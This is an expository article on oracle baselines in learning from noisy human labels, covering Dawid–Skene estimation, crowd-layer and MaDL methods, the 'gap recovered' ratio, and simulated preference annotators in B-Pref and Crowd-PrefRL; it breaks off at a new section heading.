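# Models trained on true labels as ceilings for learning from noisy human feedback

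## What a model trained on true labels is for

An oracle baseline is a model that researchers train on correct labels to judge methods that must do without them. It is used in research on learning from unreliable labels, where several annotators (people, or programs imitating people) label the same items and disagree about a fair share of them. An aggregation method then turns their answers into one training signal. The oracle baseline learns from the same items in the same way, but with the true labels in place of the annotators' answers. Researchers treat its score as a ceiling and judge each method by how close it comes. Unreliable labels are a concern well beyond image labelling. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, point out that the alignment training of large language models has used substantial amounts of crowdsourced labels.

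The need for a ceiling is easiest to see in medicine. In *Learning From Crowds* (2010), Raykar, Yu and colleagues wanted a classifier that takes measurements of a suspicious region on a scan and predicts whether it is malignant. Only a biopsy can settle that, and they note that sometimes even a biopsy can't. Biopsies are expensive and can be dangerous, so developers often train on the opinions of several radiologists instead. These radiologists range from novices to leading experts, and they disagree a lot.

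Suppose, to invent some numbers, that a new way of combining the radiologists' opinions produces a classifier that is right about 76% of the lesions. Bad labels may explain the 24% it gets wrong. But the model may also be too simple, the measurements may miss whatever distinguishes a tumour, or there may be too few scans, and better labels would fix none of these problems. To help separate these explanations, we can train the same classifier on the biopsy results. If it reaches 80%, then 20 of the 24 points of error remain even with perfect labels, and are due to the model, the features and the amount of data. The other four come from using radiologists' opinions as labels. A better aggregation method could therefore gain at most about four points, provided that the ceiling really is an upper bound, which the procedure does not guarantee.

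### The protocol

The experiment needs data for which the truth is available, and then withholds that truth from the methods. In order:

1. Take a dataset whose labels are good enough to count as true: biopsy results, the answer key of a benchmark, the reward function of a simulated robot.
2. Set some items aside for testing, and hide the true labels of the remaining items from every method under test.
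3. Obtain annotators' labels for the training items, from people or from a program that makes mistakes at a chosen rate.
4. Train a lower reference on those labels with some simple rule that any serious method ought to beat.
5. Train the method under test on the same labels.
6. Train the oracle baseline on the true labels of the same items, with the same model, features and training settings.
7. Score all three against the true labels of the test items.

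For the third step, researchers use both simulated and real annotators, sometimes in one paper. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) simulates workers for the image collections CIFAR10 and ImageNet and uses real annotators' labels for MS-COCO. Raykar and colleagues also used both. They simulated five radiologists to label 2,115 mammogram regions, each with a biopsy result and 27 measurements. For a smaller set of 75 breast MRI lesions, they had assessments from four real radiologists. Simulating annotators lets researchers choose how accurate they are, but the simulated errors may be ones that people do not make.

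Following the "same recipe" in the sixth step takes care, because the recipe includes any extra training. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a study from OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) replaced the human annotator with a small language model and trained a much larger one on its labels. In one of their tasks, the larger model did better after an extra round of training that used no labels. They gave the ceiling model the extra round too. Otherwise, the ceiling would have been too low, and part of the benefit of extra training would have been mistaken for an ability to learn well from bad labels.

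True labels are hard to keep out of a method because they can influence it without being in its training set, for instance when someone uses them to decide when to stop training. When Burns and colleagues did this on their language tasks, the student model recovered 15 percentage points more of the distance to the ceiling than it did at the end of training, and 10 points more than with a stopping rule based on the weak labels. They say that this "cheats" and is not a valid method. They also say they checked results against the true labels many times while developing their methods, so they kept their largest model and about half of the language tasks out of the development work.

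The test items matter too. Raykar and colleagues computed their mammography curves on the training set, which is a weaker test than the one in step seven. For the MRI lesions, they trained on all but one lesion, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for every lesion.

### From votes to labels

The usual lower reference is majority vote, which gives each item the label that most annotators chose. It needs no information about the annotators, but this means it can't give more weight to the more accurate ones. Suppose three annotators judge independently and answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90%, 60% and 60% of the time. The majority is right 79.2% of the time, which is less than the 90% from using the first annotator's labels alone.

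The vote doesn't account for each annotator's reliability, the probability that they report the true label. One number per annotator is often too crude. A cautious radiologist may catch nearly every cancer but also raise many false alarms, so Raykar and colleagues use two numbers: sensitivity, the probability of answering "malignant" when the lesion is malignant, and specificity, the probability of answering "benign" when it is benign. With more than two classes, each annotator needs a confusion matrix, a table that gives the probability of every possible answer for every possible true label.

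Given the reliabilities, good weights follow. In the model of Raykar and colleagues an annotator's vote counts in proportion to

logit(sensitivity) + logit(specificity), where logit(p) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)).

The best simulated radiologist, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, gets a weight of about 5.1. The second expert (0.80 and 0.85) gets 3.1. The three novices, all somewhat better than chance, get 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5. The second expert therefore outweighs all three combined, whereas under majority vote the novices would outvote both experts whenever they agreed.

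The difficulty is circular. Measuring an annotator's reliability takes true labels, and the whole point was to manage without them. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way round this for errors in patient records, by estimating the reliabilities and the labels together. The procedure starts from a guess at the truth, for which the majority vote will do. It then alternates between two steps:

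- Treat the current guess as the truth and count how often each annotator agrees with it, class by class. These counts give estimates of the reliabilities.
- Use those reliabilities to work out, for each item, the probability of each possible true label given the votes. These probabilities are the new guess.

After some rounds the estimates stop changing. Annotators who consistently agree with the other good annotators end up with high weights, while those who answer at random end up with almost none. The method can settle on a local optimum, so the starting guess matters. It also assumes that annotators' errors are independent given the true label. Raykar and colleagues concede that this is false in their own field, because advanced cancers are so easy to spot that nearly all radiologists give them the same label. Their contribution was to estimate the classifier in the same loop, so that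 the estimate of the true label draws on the scan as well as the votes.

The gain over majority vote can be large. Ibrahim and colleagues give error rates for three datasets labelled by Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. Majority vote left 34.85%, 21.29% and 10.31% of the labels wrong, and the Dawid–Skene procedure cut this to 30.02%, 12.03% and 7.25%. These are errors in the training labels, not in the predictions of a classifier trained on them. A classifier may average out many of the errors if they are scattered at random, or learn them if they follow a pattern. A count of wrong labels therefore cannot replace the oracle baseline, which measures how much the wrong labels reduce the finished model's performance.

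### When the label is a preference

Much of the human feedback that shapes AI systems comes as comparisons: an annotator looks at two answers from a chatbot, or two clips of a robot walking, and picks the better one. A reward model turns such choices into a score r for each option. The customary link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, in which

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

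The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores. Annotators should pick A 50% of the time if the scores are equal, 73% if A leads by 1, and 95% if A leads by 3. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. Burns and colleagues do this with a language model that reads each answer and outputs one number. *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) does it for simulated robots, scoring each clip by adding up the predicted rewards at its time steps.

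The protocol carries over if there is a source of true labels. In the robot experiments, the simulator's reward function provides them, and the true label of a pair is the clip that earned more reward. For chatbot answers, the "true" label is generally a human's choice, and people disagree about whether preferences have a correct answer at all.

Oracle baselines can also separate more sources of loss than labels and everything else. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) does this for reward models that learn from a weaker model's labels on one dataset and are then tested on comparisons from another. The best method, ANCHOR, scored on average 5.45 points below a model trained on true labels from the new dataset. A model trained on true labels from the old dataset fell short of the same ceiling by 5.22 points on average, so the change of dataset accounts for nearly all of ANCHOR's loss and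 the weak labels for about 0.2 of a point. The three other methods fell short by 6.27, 6.37 and 8.05 points, and the same subtraction attributes between 1 and 3 points of each loss to the weak labels.

### Gap recovered

To compare methods across tasks, researchers usually turn the three scores into a single fraction:

gap recovered = (method − lower reference) ÷ (oracle baseline − lower reference).

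In the invented radiology example, if majority vote reaches 70%, the method 76% and the oracle baseline 80%, then the method has recovered 6 of 10 possible points, or 60%. A score of 0% would mean that the method did no better than majority vote, and 100% that it did as well as it would have with the true labels.

Burns and colleagues named this ratio "performance gap recovered". They use the small model that supplied the labels as the lower reference, instead of a majority vote. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) notes that later work on the same problem has kept both the ratio and the three models behind it. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) writes the ratio in terms of excess risk, the error beyond what is unavoidable, and remarks that it usually lies between 0 and 1. It is negative when a method does worse than the lower reference, and above 1 when a method passes the ceiling.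 ANCHOR, for example, beat its ceiling by 0.11 points on average on data like its training data.

If the annotators in the example were good enough for majority vote to reach 79%, with the oracle baseline still at 80%, the gap would be only one point. A method that recovered 60% of it would score 79.6%. If luck with the test items raised that score by half a point, the ratio would rise from 60% to 110%.

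| Lower reference | Distance to an oracle baseline of 80% | Score that recovers 60% | Gap recovered if that score comes out half a point higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10 points | 76.0% | 65% |
| 75% | 5 points | 78.0% | 70% |
| 79% | 1 point | 79.6% | 110% |

If g is the gap recovered and D is the distance between the two references, a small error e in the method's score changes g by e ÷ D. The same error in the oracle baseline's score changes g by −g × e ÷ D, and in the lower reference's score by −(1 − g) × e ÷ D. All three errors are divided by D, so they change g more as D shrinks. With 500 test items and an accuracy near 80%, the standard error of a single score is about 1.8 points, which is more than the distance in the last row. Some of this error cancels because all three models are tested on the same items, but far from all of it.

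*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) checks whether its test set was large enough. The main experiments used 500 mathematics problems, so each problem counted for 0.2 points. On a set of 5,000, the weak model scored 9.34% instead of 11.4%, and the ceiling scored 20.12% instead of 19.6%. The gap between them therefore grew by almost a third, from 8.2 points to 10.8. The share of the gap recovered was only slightly lower on the larger set, and the paper concludes that the small set is good enough. That seems fair for a gap of eight points, but it would not be if the gap were only one point.

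Reports should always show the three raw scores next to the ratio. Burns and colleagues report the median over their 22 language tasks, so a single task with a tiny distance between the references cannot distort the summary by itself. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) avoids the division by using the squared difference between the student's predictions and the ceiling model's, which stays finite however close the references are. A tiny distance is also a result. If training on majority-vote labels gives 79% and training on perfect labels gives 80%, the annotators' mistakes did little harm, and the money would be better spent on scans or a better model.

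The ratio also does not account for the option of training only on the few true labels a developer may have. *Discrepancies are Virtue* proposes a second measure that does, dividing the excess risk of the model trained on those few true labels by that of the model trained on weak labels. If the result is below 1, training on the true labels alone works better, whatever share of the gap the weak labels recovered.

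### Four things called an oracle

The word "oracle" causes a good deal of confusion in this literature because it is used for at least four different points of comparison, and a shortfall means something different for each.

One type is the oracle baseline described so far, a model trained on true labels. *Clinical Tagging with Joint Probabilistic Models* (2016), which learns to tag patient records from noisy indicators, includes an "Oracle MLE", the same statistical model fitted to the true tags. The paper describes it as an upper bound that nobody could use in practice, but that is useful for showing how close learning from the noisy labels comes to optimal performance. Its lower reference point treats the noisy indicators as if they were the true tags.

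An aggregator that knows how reliable each annotator is, but not the true labels, is a weaker thing. Ibrahim and colleagues derive the best rule for this case, though without calling it an oracle. For each item it picks the class k that maximises

ln(frequency of k) + the sum over annotators of ln P(this annotator's answer, if the truth is k).

With the three annotators from before, right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, and two equally common classes, the best possible rule for combining their votes always follows the first annotator. It is still wrong on a tenth of the items, whereas an oracle baseline trains on no wrong labels. A method's shortfall against this aggregator comes from having to estimate the reliabilities, and the remaining distance to the true labels comes from information missing from the votes. Features can supply some of that information, so a method that also uses the scans,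 like that of Raykar and colleagues, could in principle beat an aggregator that uses only votes. Papers sometimes mix these two reference points. *Clinical Tagging* gives all the competing methods the correct error rates of the noisy indicators, so their distance from its Oracle MLE does not include the error from estimating those rates.

In preference learning, the oracle is often a simulated annotator that makes no mistakes. Chhan and colleagues simulate crowds of 7, 11 or 15 fallible users and compare them with an "Oracle" that always prefers the clip with the higher true reward. They train the reward model and the robot in the same way on either set of answers. This would be an oracle baseline if the set of comparisons were fixed. But the robots learn while comparisons are still being collected, and each new batch of clips comes from the robot's current behaviour. A robot trained on perfect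 feedback soon walks differently from one trained on feedback from a noisy crowd, so the annotators in the two runs label different clips. The gap between the runs reflects this difference in clips as well as the errors in the labels.

The fourth reference is a policy (the robot's rule for choosing actions) trained directly on the true reward, with no annotators. This is ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the environment returns a number after every action. A method that learns from comparisons can fall short of this policy even when every comparison is correct, because "clip A is better than clip B" carries far less information than a reward at each step. If a paper uses this policy as its ceiling, the gap recovered understates how well the aggregation method works, because part of the gap is a loss that no aggregation method could have avoided. A paper can correct for this by also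 training a policy on comparisons from the error-free annotator and using that policy as the ceiling.

In an older usage from learning theory, an "oracle" is anything that answers requests for labels, whether correctly or not. In *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019), each crowd worker is a "noisy oracle" who flips labels with a probability specific to that worker, and only an "expert oracle" is trustworthy. Noisy oracles in this sense produce the label errors whose effect an oracle baseline measures.

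## The ceiling in classification from crowd labels

The case for using true-label training as a ceiling is strongest in classification, because each item has a correct label regardless of what annotators answer, such as whether a lesion is malignant or whether a photo shows a dog or a cat. Studies from 2010 and 2018 measured methods against such a ceiling, and more recent benchmarks show how much closer methods have come to it since.

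### Two coins and a classifier

Raykar and colleagues treat a radiologist's sensitivity and specificity as the biases of two coins. She flips the first coin if the lesion is malignant and the second if it is benign, then reports the truth on heads and the opposite on tails. They assume the biases are the same for every lesion, which they acknowledge is not entirely true, since some radiologists are better at spotting certain kinds of tumour.

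The classifier is a logistic regression, which turns the measurements of a lesion into a probability p that it is malignant. The estimation procedure, expectation–maximisation or EM, is the alternation that Dawid and Skene used, with the classifier added to the loop. Each round has three parts:

1. For every lesion, combine the votes with the classifier's opinion. Let a be the probability of seeing exactly these votes if the lesion is malignant, and b the probability if it is benign. The new estimate that the lesion is malignant is μ = a × p ÷ (a × p + b × (1 − p)).
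2. Re-estimate each radiologist's coins. Her sensitivity is the sum of μ over the lesions she called malignant, divided by the sum of μ over all lesions. Her specificity comes from the same calculation with 1 − μ and the lesions she called benign.
3. Refit the classifier, using μ as the label. A lesion with μ = 0.8 counts as 0.8 of a malignant lesion and 0.2 of a benign one.

If both experts among the five simulated radiologists label a lesion malignant and all three novices label it benign, majority vote makes it benign. But given the radiologists' actual sensitivities and specificities, these votes are about 32 times as likely for a malignant lesion as for a benign one. If the scan adds no information to the base rate of 23.5% malignant regions, μ, the estimated probability that the lesion is malignant, is 91%. If the classifier puts the probability at only 1% based on the scan, μ is 24%,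 because the evidence from the scan outweighs the experts' votes.

The results are areas under the ROC curve (AUCs). An AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a random malignant lesion a higher score than a random benign one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the five simulated radiologists, the classifier reached 0.882 when trained on majority-vote labels, 0.913 with EM and 0.915 with the biopsy results. EM therefore closed 94% of the AUC gap between majority-vote and biopsy labels.

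The conditions were very favourable, though. The model was tested on its training set, which may not matter much because a logistic regression on 27 measurements can't memorise 2,115 regions. A bigger advantage is that the simulated radiologists' labels were generated by flipping two independent coins, so everything EM assumes about annotators was true by construction.

Raykar and colleagues also tried a harder panel of one expert and seven novices. Training on majority-vote labels gave an AUC of 0.884, EM gave 0.906 and training on the biopsies again gave 0.915, so the share of the gap between majority vote and biopsies that EM recovered fell to 71%. When the panel went from five radiologists to these eight, the AUC of the majority-vote labels themselves dropped from 0.962 to 0.872, but the classifier trained on them didn't get any worse (0.882 and 0.884). The novices' extra mistakes were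 random, so they probably averaged out.

Estimating the labels and the classifier together, as EM did, also improved the results. In another comparison on the mammograms, Raykar and colleagues first estimated the labels from the votes alone and then trained the classifier. This gave an AUC of 0.884, compared with 0.905 for the joint procedure.

The MRI data are a better test because they come from real radiologists and include held-out lesions. Majority vote reached an AUC of 0.828, EM 0.879 and the biopsy labels 0.909, so EM recovered 63% of the gap. But there were only 28 malignant and 47 benign lesions. Moving one malignant lesion from below all the benign ones to above them all would raise the AUC by 1/28, or 0.036, which is more than the 0.030 separating EM from the ceiling. The result fits the claim that EM closes more than half the gap with real radiologists, but 75 lesions are too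 few to establish it.

### The crowd layer

Rodrigues and Pereira (2018), in *Deep Learning from Crowds*, wanted a method that would work with neural networks and avoid the difficulties of EM, such as deciding how often to re-estimate the annotators' reliability. Re-estimating after every small batch of images leaves too little evidence for each estimate, but training the network to completion each time is slow. They found that re-estimating once per pass through the data usually worked, but the best schedule varied between datasets.

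Their alternative, the crowd layer, sits on top of the network during training. The network takes an image and outputs a probability for each class. The crowd layer uses a separate small matrix for each annotator to convert those probabilities into a prediction of that annotator's label. Training compares this prediction with the annotator's actual label, if there is one, and adjusts both the matrix and the network. After training, the researcher removes the crowd layer and keeps the network.

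One of their simulated annotators labels 90% of dogs correctly but also labels 80% of cats as dogs. Training an ordinary network on this annotator's labels would push it towards predicting "dog" for most of the cats. With a crowd layer, the annotator's matrix can capture this tendency to label cats as dogs. The network can then give "cat" a high probability and still predict the annotator's "dog" label correctly, so the label doesn't push it towards the wrong class.

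This flexibility carries a risk that the network could swap cats and dogs and the matrices could swap them back, with the annotators' labels predicted just as well. Rodrigues and Pereira therefore start every matrix as the identity, which amounts to assuming at first that annotators' labels match the network's output. They also found that using more parameters per annotator than the matrix contains caused such problems.

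They tested the layer on four tasks and, for each, trained a network on the true labels as a reference point. The first task used simulated annotators. The other three used workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, who sorted photos of scenes into eight classes (LabelMe), guessed a film reviewer's rating from the text of the review, or marked the names of people, places and organisations in news sentences. The crowd layer scores below are for its best variant on each task.

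| Task and score | Majority vote | EM | Crowd layer | True labels | Gap recovered by crowd layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs vs. Cats, accuracy | 71.4% | 80.2% | 80.3% | 84.9% | 66% |
| LabelMe, accuracy | 76.7% | 82.7% | 83.2% | 90.0% | 48% |
| Film reviews, variance explained | 31.5% (mean rating) | 33.0% | 39.3% | 46.0% | 54% |
| Names in news, F1 | 0.546 | 0.575 | 0.624 | 0.725 | 44% |

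The accuracies of the five annotators in the Dogs vs. Cats experiment are known, so we can calculate how accurate their combined votes were. Majority vote gets about 93% of the dogs right but only 75% of the cats, or 84% overall. A known-reliability aggregator, which weighs the votes as well as possible without seeing the images, would be right about 91% of the time. The network trained on majority-vote labels was right only 71% of the time, far below the 84% accuracy of those labels. Most of the label errors are cats labeled as dogs, so the network probably learned them.

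For the film reviews, the best variant was one of the simplest. It learns how far each worker's ratings run too high or too low, as a single number. A variant that stretched or shrank each worker's ratings did slightly worse than taking the mean, so its gap recovered was negative.

The average sizes of these gaps are fairly trustworthy because Rodrigues and Pereira ran the methods 30 times with different random starting points. But they used true labels to help choose the network's architecture for Dogs vs. Cats, which a developer with only crowd labels couldn't do.

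### What the distance adds to a ranking

On Dogs vs. Cats, the crowd layer scores highest and EM second, but their scores differ by less than 0.1 of a point, while individual runs of either method typically varied by more than a point. The choice between them therefore hardly matters. Both are about 4.6 points below the ceiling, which leaves room for a worthwhile improvement.

The ceiling also helps to decide what to improve next. On LabelMe, the network with the crowd layer gets 16.8% of the test images wrong, and it would still get about 10% wrong with perfect labels. Better labels, or better use of the existing ones, could therefore remove up to two fifths of the errors. On Dogs vs. Cats, they could remove less than a quarter, so a developer would do better to work on the network or gather more photos. These conclusions don't depend on which of the top two methods in the table ranks first.

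The ceiling can be more informative when F1, the measure for the news sentences, is split into precision (the share of the names the network marks that are real) and recall (the share of the real names it finds). With majority-vote labels, precision was 0.664 and recall was 0.464. With true labels, they were 0.711 and 0.740. The noisy labels therefore lowered precision by only about 0.05 but recall by about 0.28. A plausible reason is that workers overlook names, and majority voting leaves out any name that only a minority of them noticed. The crowd layer raised recall to 0.593, almost halfway to the ceiling, and left precision where it was. A project that uses this crowd would probably gain more from having workers look harder for names than from reducing the number they mark wrongly.

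The percentages in the table's last column depend partly on the mix of annotators, so they don't show that the crowd layer works better on cats than on news. In the mammography experiments, the ceiling was 0.915 with both panels, and majority vote scored nearly the same with one panel as with the other. EM recovered 94% with the first panel and 71% with the second, because the second had a single expert.

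The percentage of the gap that a method closes can mislead even when the annotators are of the same kind. In *Multi-annotator Deep Learning*, Herde, Huseljic and Sick (2023) simulated ten annotators in the same way for several datasets. One annotator answers wrongly on purpose, and the rest are better at some classes or kinds of image than at others. On a set of printed capital letters, their method, MaDL, raised accuracy from 87.8% with majority vote to 93.5%, with a ceiling of 96.1%. On the small photographs of CIFAR10, it raised accuracy from 78.9% to 84.6%, with a ceiling of 93.3%. Both gains are 5.7 points, but MaDL closed 69% of the gap for the letters and 40% for the photographs. The photographs are harder to learn from bad labels, so majority vote leaves a bigger gap.

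Percentages based on different scores are also hard to compare. AUC measures the share of pairs ordered correctly, accuracy measures the share of items labelled correctly, and F1 measures neither. Dividing by the gap removes the units, but equal percentages still don't necessarily mean equal progress. The percentages are safest for comparing methods on one dataset with the same labels, score and two reference models.

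### Newer methods on real annotators

The crowd layer has one fixed confusion matrix per annotator, but in MaDL a second network predicts one for every combination of annotator and image. MaDL can therefore model an annotator who is good with sharp photos of jaguars and bad with blurry ones. It also gives less weight to each annotator in a group that makes similar mistakes, so that many people who share a misconception can't simply outvote a few who know better.

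Herde and colleagues compared MaDL with five earlier methods on LabelMe and on a set of songs that Mechanical Turk workers had sorted into ten genres. Both reference models used the same architecture as MaDL. CoNAL, one of the stronger earlier methods, extends the crowd layer with a matrix for confusions that all annotators share.

| Training signal | LabelMe accuracy | Gap recovered | Music accuracy | Gap recovered |
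|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 81.0% | 0% | 64.6% | 0% |
| Crowd layer | 85.7% | 45% | 67.5% | 21% |
| CoNAL | 86.6% | 54% | 70.8% | 45% |
| MaDL | 86.7% | 55% | 74.3% | 70% |
| True labels | 91.4% | 100% | 78.5% | 100% |

Newer methods have narrowed the gap to the ceiling with real annotators, by a lot for music but only slightly for LabelMe. On music, the crowd layer was 11 points below the ceiling, and MaDL is about 4 points below. On LabelMe, the gap shrank from 5.7 points to 4.7, and CoNAL had already made almost all of that improvement by 2021.

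MaDL scores 86.7% on LabelMe, 3.5 points above the 83.2% that Rodrigues and Pereira reported for the crowd layer. Only about one point of that difference comes from the method, because the crowd layer reaches 85.7% in the newer experiments. The rest comes from changes in how the networks were trained and tested, and majority vote also rose between the two papers, from 76.7% to 81.0%.

The music results are less certain than the LabelMe ones. The test set has 300 songs, so the 6.8-point gap between the crowd layer and MaDL is about 20 songs. It's also less clear that a song has a true genre than that a lesion has a true diagnosis. Some of the gap to the ceiling may come from workers who distinguish two genres differently from whoever labelled the collection. The model trained on the collection's own labels has an advantage there because the test labels follow the same distinctions.

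Two years later, in *crowd-hpo*, Herde, Lührs and colleagues (2025) ran a larger benchmark of 13 methods on 35 sets of labels from real people. They again trained a reference model on the true labels. The 35 sets come from only five collections (LabelMe and the songs, plus animal photos, news articles and film reviews), each in seven versions that keep all or some of the labels. Five collections is still more than usual. None of the 15 earlier studies they list used more than five datasets with real annotators, and most relied mainly on simulated annotators.

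Majority vote consistently came last across these sets, and three methods from 2023 and 2024 (geo-reg-f, coin-net and annot-mix) did well regardless of how the researchers chose the training settings. The order of the other methods depended on those settings. On the news articles, for example, the crowd layer fell from first with default settings to fifth after tuning, while MaDL rose from ninth to first. This is another reason to look at distances from the ceiling, although tuning changes the ceiling too. On the songs, the error rate of the model trained on true labels fell from 24.6% with default settings to around 19% after tuning.

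The gap to the ceiling can remain wide when labels are scarce. In one version of the music data, each song keeps a single randomly chosen crowd label, and 47% of these labels are wrong. With settings tuned on true labels, a network trained directly on these crowd labels gets 39.2% of the test songs wrong, against 18.7% for the ceiling. The crowd layer lowers the error only to 38.7%. MaDL lowers it to 35.1% and geo-reg-w, a sibling of geo-reg-f, to 31.4%, which closes 20% and 38% of the gap, respectively.

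MaDL had recovered 70% of the gap on these songs when it had all their labels. With one label per song, no two workers judge the same song, so disagreements can't show who is unreliable. The Dawid–Skene procedure, which uses only the votes, scores exactly the same as majority vote. A method can still get some evidence of reliability by checking whether a worker's labels fit those that other workers gave to similar-sounding songs, but this evidence is much weaker. For a crowd like this one, collecting a second or third label for each song may well help more than a better method.

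Accuracy also doesn't show how well calibrated a classifier is, and several of the newer methods do badly on this. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. In medicine, calibration can matter as much as accuracy. The 2023 comparison by Herde and colleagues includes the log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so lower is better. On LabelMe it was 0.72 for majority vote, 0.62 for MaDL and 0.58 for true labels. The crowd layer, which had recovered 45% of the gap in accuracy, had a log loss of 1.77, and CoNAL had 2.74. These two figures varied a great deal between runs, but they suggest that both methods were right more often than majority vote and far too confident when they were wrong.

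Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, found a similar trade-off on six datasets with crowd labels and known true labels. Several methods beat majority vote on F1, but none significantly improved both F1 and calibration, and the ones with the best F1 seemed to be poorly calibrated. Their own method uses item response models, which come from the theory of school tests. In the simplest version, the probability that an annotator is right is a logistic function of the annotator's ability minus the item's difficulty, so the model doesn't assume that an annotator's error rates are the same for every item. When they used estimates from this model to decide which examples the classifier should train on at each stage, the classifier stayed better calibrated than those trained with the other crowd methods, but didn't match the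 best of them on F1.

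## The ceiling in preference learning with simulated annotators

In a simulated control task, whichever of two clips of a walking robot earned more total reward under the task's reward function counts as the better one. The learner has no access to this reward, but researchers use it to score the trained robot.

Simulated annotators are then free and fast, because a program only has to compare two totals. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) argues that collecting real human answers would make it too slow to test many candidate methods, and that nobody has access to the reward function in a person's head. Earlier work, including the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues that brought comparisons to deep reinforcement learning, had tested methods on a program that always picks the better clip. But a method that learns from such a program is training on true labels, so there is no gap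 to measure. To study unreliable feedback, researchers need a rule for how simulated annotators make mistakes.

### A formula for mistakes

B-Pref is a benchmark with two walking tasks and two tasks for a robot arm, and its annotators follow a modified Bradley–Terry model. Let G be the reward of a clip as the annotator perceives it, for a clip of H time steps with reward r(t) at step t:

G(clip) = the sum over t of γ^(H − t) × r(t)

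P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × (G(A) − G(B)))).

The program draws an answer with this probability and then reverses it with probability ε.

The rationality β controls how strongly the annotator responds to a difference in reward. At β = 0 the annotator picks at random, and as β grows the probability of picking the clip with the higher G approaches 1. A discount γ below 1 makes the annotator give more weight to later steps. With γ = 0.9 and a clip of 50 steps, the last ten steps carry about 65% of the weight, so a robot that stumbles early and recovers looks nearly as good as one that never stumbled. The random error ε is the probability that the annotator accidentally gives the opposite of the intended answer, and it is the same for every pair.

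The formula gives these error rates for an annotator with no short-sightedness:

| Annotator | Clips differ by 0.5 | Clips differ by 1 | Clips differ by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1, ε = 0 | 38% | 27% | 5% |
| β unlimited, ε = 0.1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| β = 1, ε = 0.1 | 40% | 32% | 14% |

Errors from a low β fall mostly on pairs of nearly equal clips, where choosing the wrong one does little harm. A Bradley–Terry reward model also accounts for these errors, because it models choices with the same type of formula. It doesn't account for random reversals, so if the robot walks in one clip and lies on its back in the other, a single reversed answer can pull the scores far in the wrong direction.

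Annotators can also decline to choose. One kind skips a pair if neither clip earns enough reward, and another declares a tie if the two rewards are close. Both thresholds are a tenth of the current robot's average reward over a clip of that length, so they rise as the robot improves.

Lee and colleagues simulated six annotators, one with no faults (Oracle) and five with one fault each: Stoc (β = 1), Mistake (ε = 0.1), Myopic (γ = 0.9), Skip and Equal. Others have adopted these annotators. For example, *RIME* (2024), a method for learning from noisy preferences, uses Oracle, Equal and Mistake, with the same threshold for ties.

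The two learning algorithms in the benchmark did fairly well with Oracle, Skip and Equal but often badly with Mistake and Stoc, even though Mistake reverses only one answer in ten. Training on softened labels, which treat each answer as 95% certain, barely helped.

On the harder walking task, with a four-legged robot, Skip and Equal led to better results than Oracle, probably because Oracle must name a winner even when two clips are practically the same, so the reward model learns to separate them as if the difference mattered. Rating such clips as about equal is truthful and more informative than picking one. Always naming the better clip therefore doesn't necessarily give the highest score possible with honest feedback.

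### Fifteen fallible users

B-Pref simulates one annotator at a time. Chhan and colleagues used B-Pref's formula to simulate crowds for Crowd-PrefRL, drawing each user's β between 0.1 and 10, γ between 0.98 and 1, and ε between 0 and 0.2. Most users had error rates between 15% and 40%. They aimed for these rates because an earlier study of preference feedback had found that people erred 12% to 37% of the time.

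Their aggregation method is the spectral meta-learner, which Parisi and colleagues had developed in 2014 for combining classifiers. If a vote for clip A counts as +1 and a vote for clip B as −1, the combined label is the sign of

v₁ × (vote of user 1) + v₂ × (vote of user 2) + … ,

where the weights v are the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix of the users' votes. The matrix records how much each pair of users vote alike. If errors are independent and each option is right half the time, two users who are right with probabilities p and q have a covariance of (2p − 1) × (2q − 1). That is 0.16 for a user who is right 90% of the time and one who is right 60% of the time, but only 0.04 for two users who are right 60% of the time. Good annotators therefore agree more with everybody, and the eigenvector gives them more weight, without any true labels or repeated rounds of estimation.

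The weights are not optimal. In a crowd with one 90% user and fourteen 60% users, the rule as Chhan and colleagues describe it would give the best user about 2.5 times the weight of each of the others, while someone who knew the reliabilities would give that user 5.4 times the weight. The rule also assumes that users make errors independently. This isn't quite true of the simulated users, who are all more likely to be wrong when a pair of clips is close. In that way the test is harder than the one with simulated radiologists, who were built to meet every assumption of the method.

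Chhan and colleagues tested the labels themselves on Walker-walk, a task with a two-legged robot, by drawing 100 random crowds each of 7, 11 and 15 users. The spectral rule had a lower error rate than majority vote in about 90% of the crowds, mostly by up to 4 percentage points. It also beat the best single user in nearly all of them. The advantage grew with the spread in the users' error rates, as we'd expect, since there is little to gain from weighting users who are all equally accurate.

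They then trained robots using two crowds of 15 annotators. They picked one crowd for which the spectral rule's error rate was about 4 percentage points lower than majority vote's, and another for which the two rules did about equally well. The ceiling was the same learning algorithm trained with an annotator that never makes mistakes. With the first crowd, the spectral labels led to higher returns (total true reward per episode) than majority vote on all three tasks, Walker-walk, Quadruped-walk and Cheetah-run, and came close to the ceiling on the first two. With the second crowd, the gains were small.

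"Close" is a judgement from the learning curves. The paper gives no figures for the returns, so we can't calculate how much of the gap was recovered. Chhan and colleagues ran each method ten times per task, dropped the two best and two worst runs, and averaged the remaining six. This keeps outliers from dominating the average and doesn't obviously favour any method, but if a method failed completely in two runs out of ten, the curves wouldn't show it. The error bands also understate how much a new run could vary, because they are based on only the middle six runs.

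### An annotator who is always wrong

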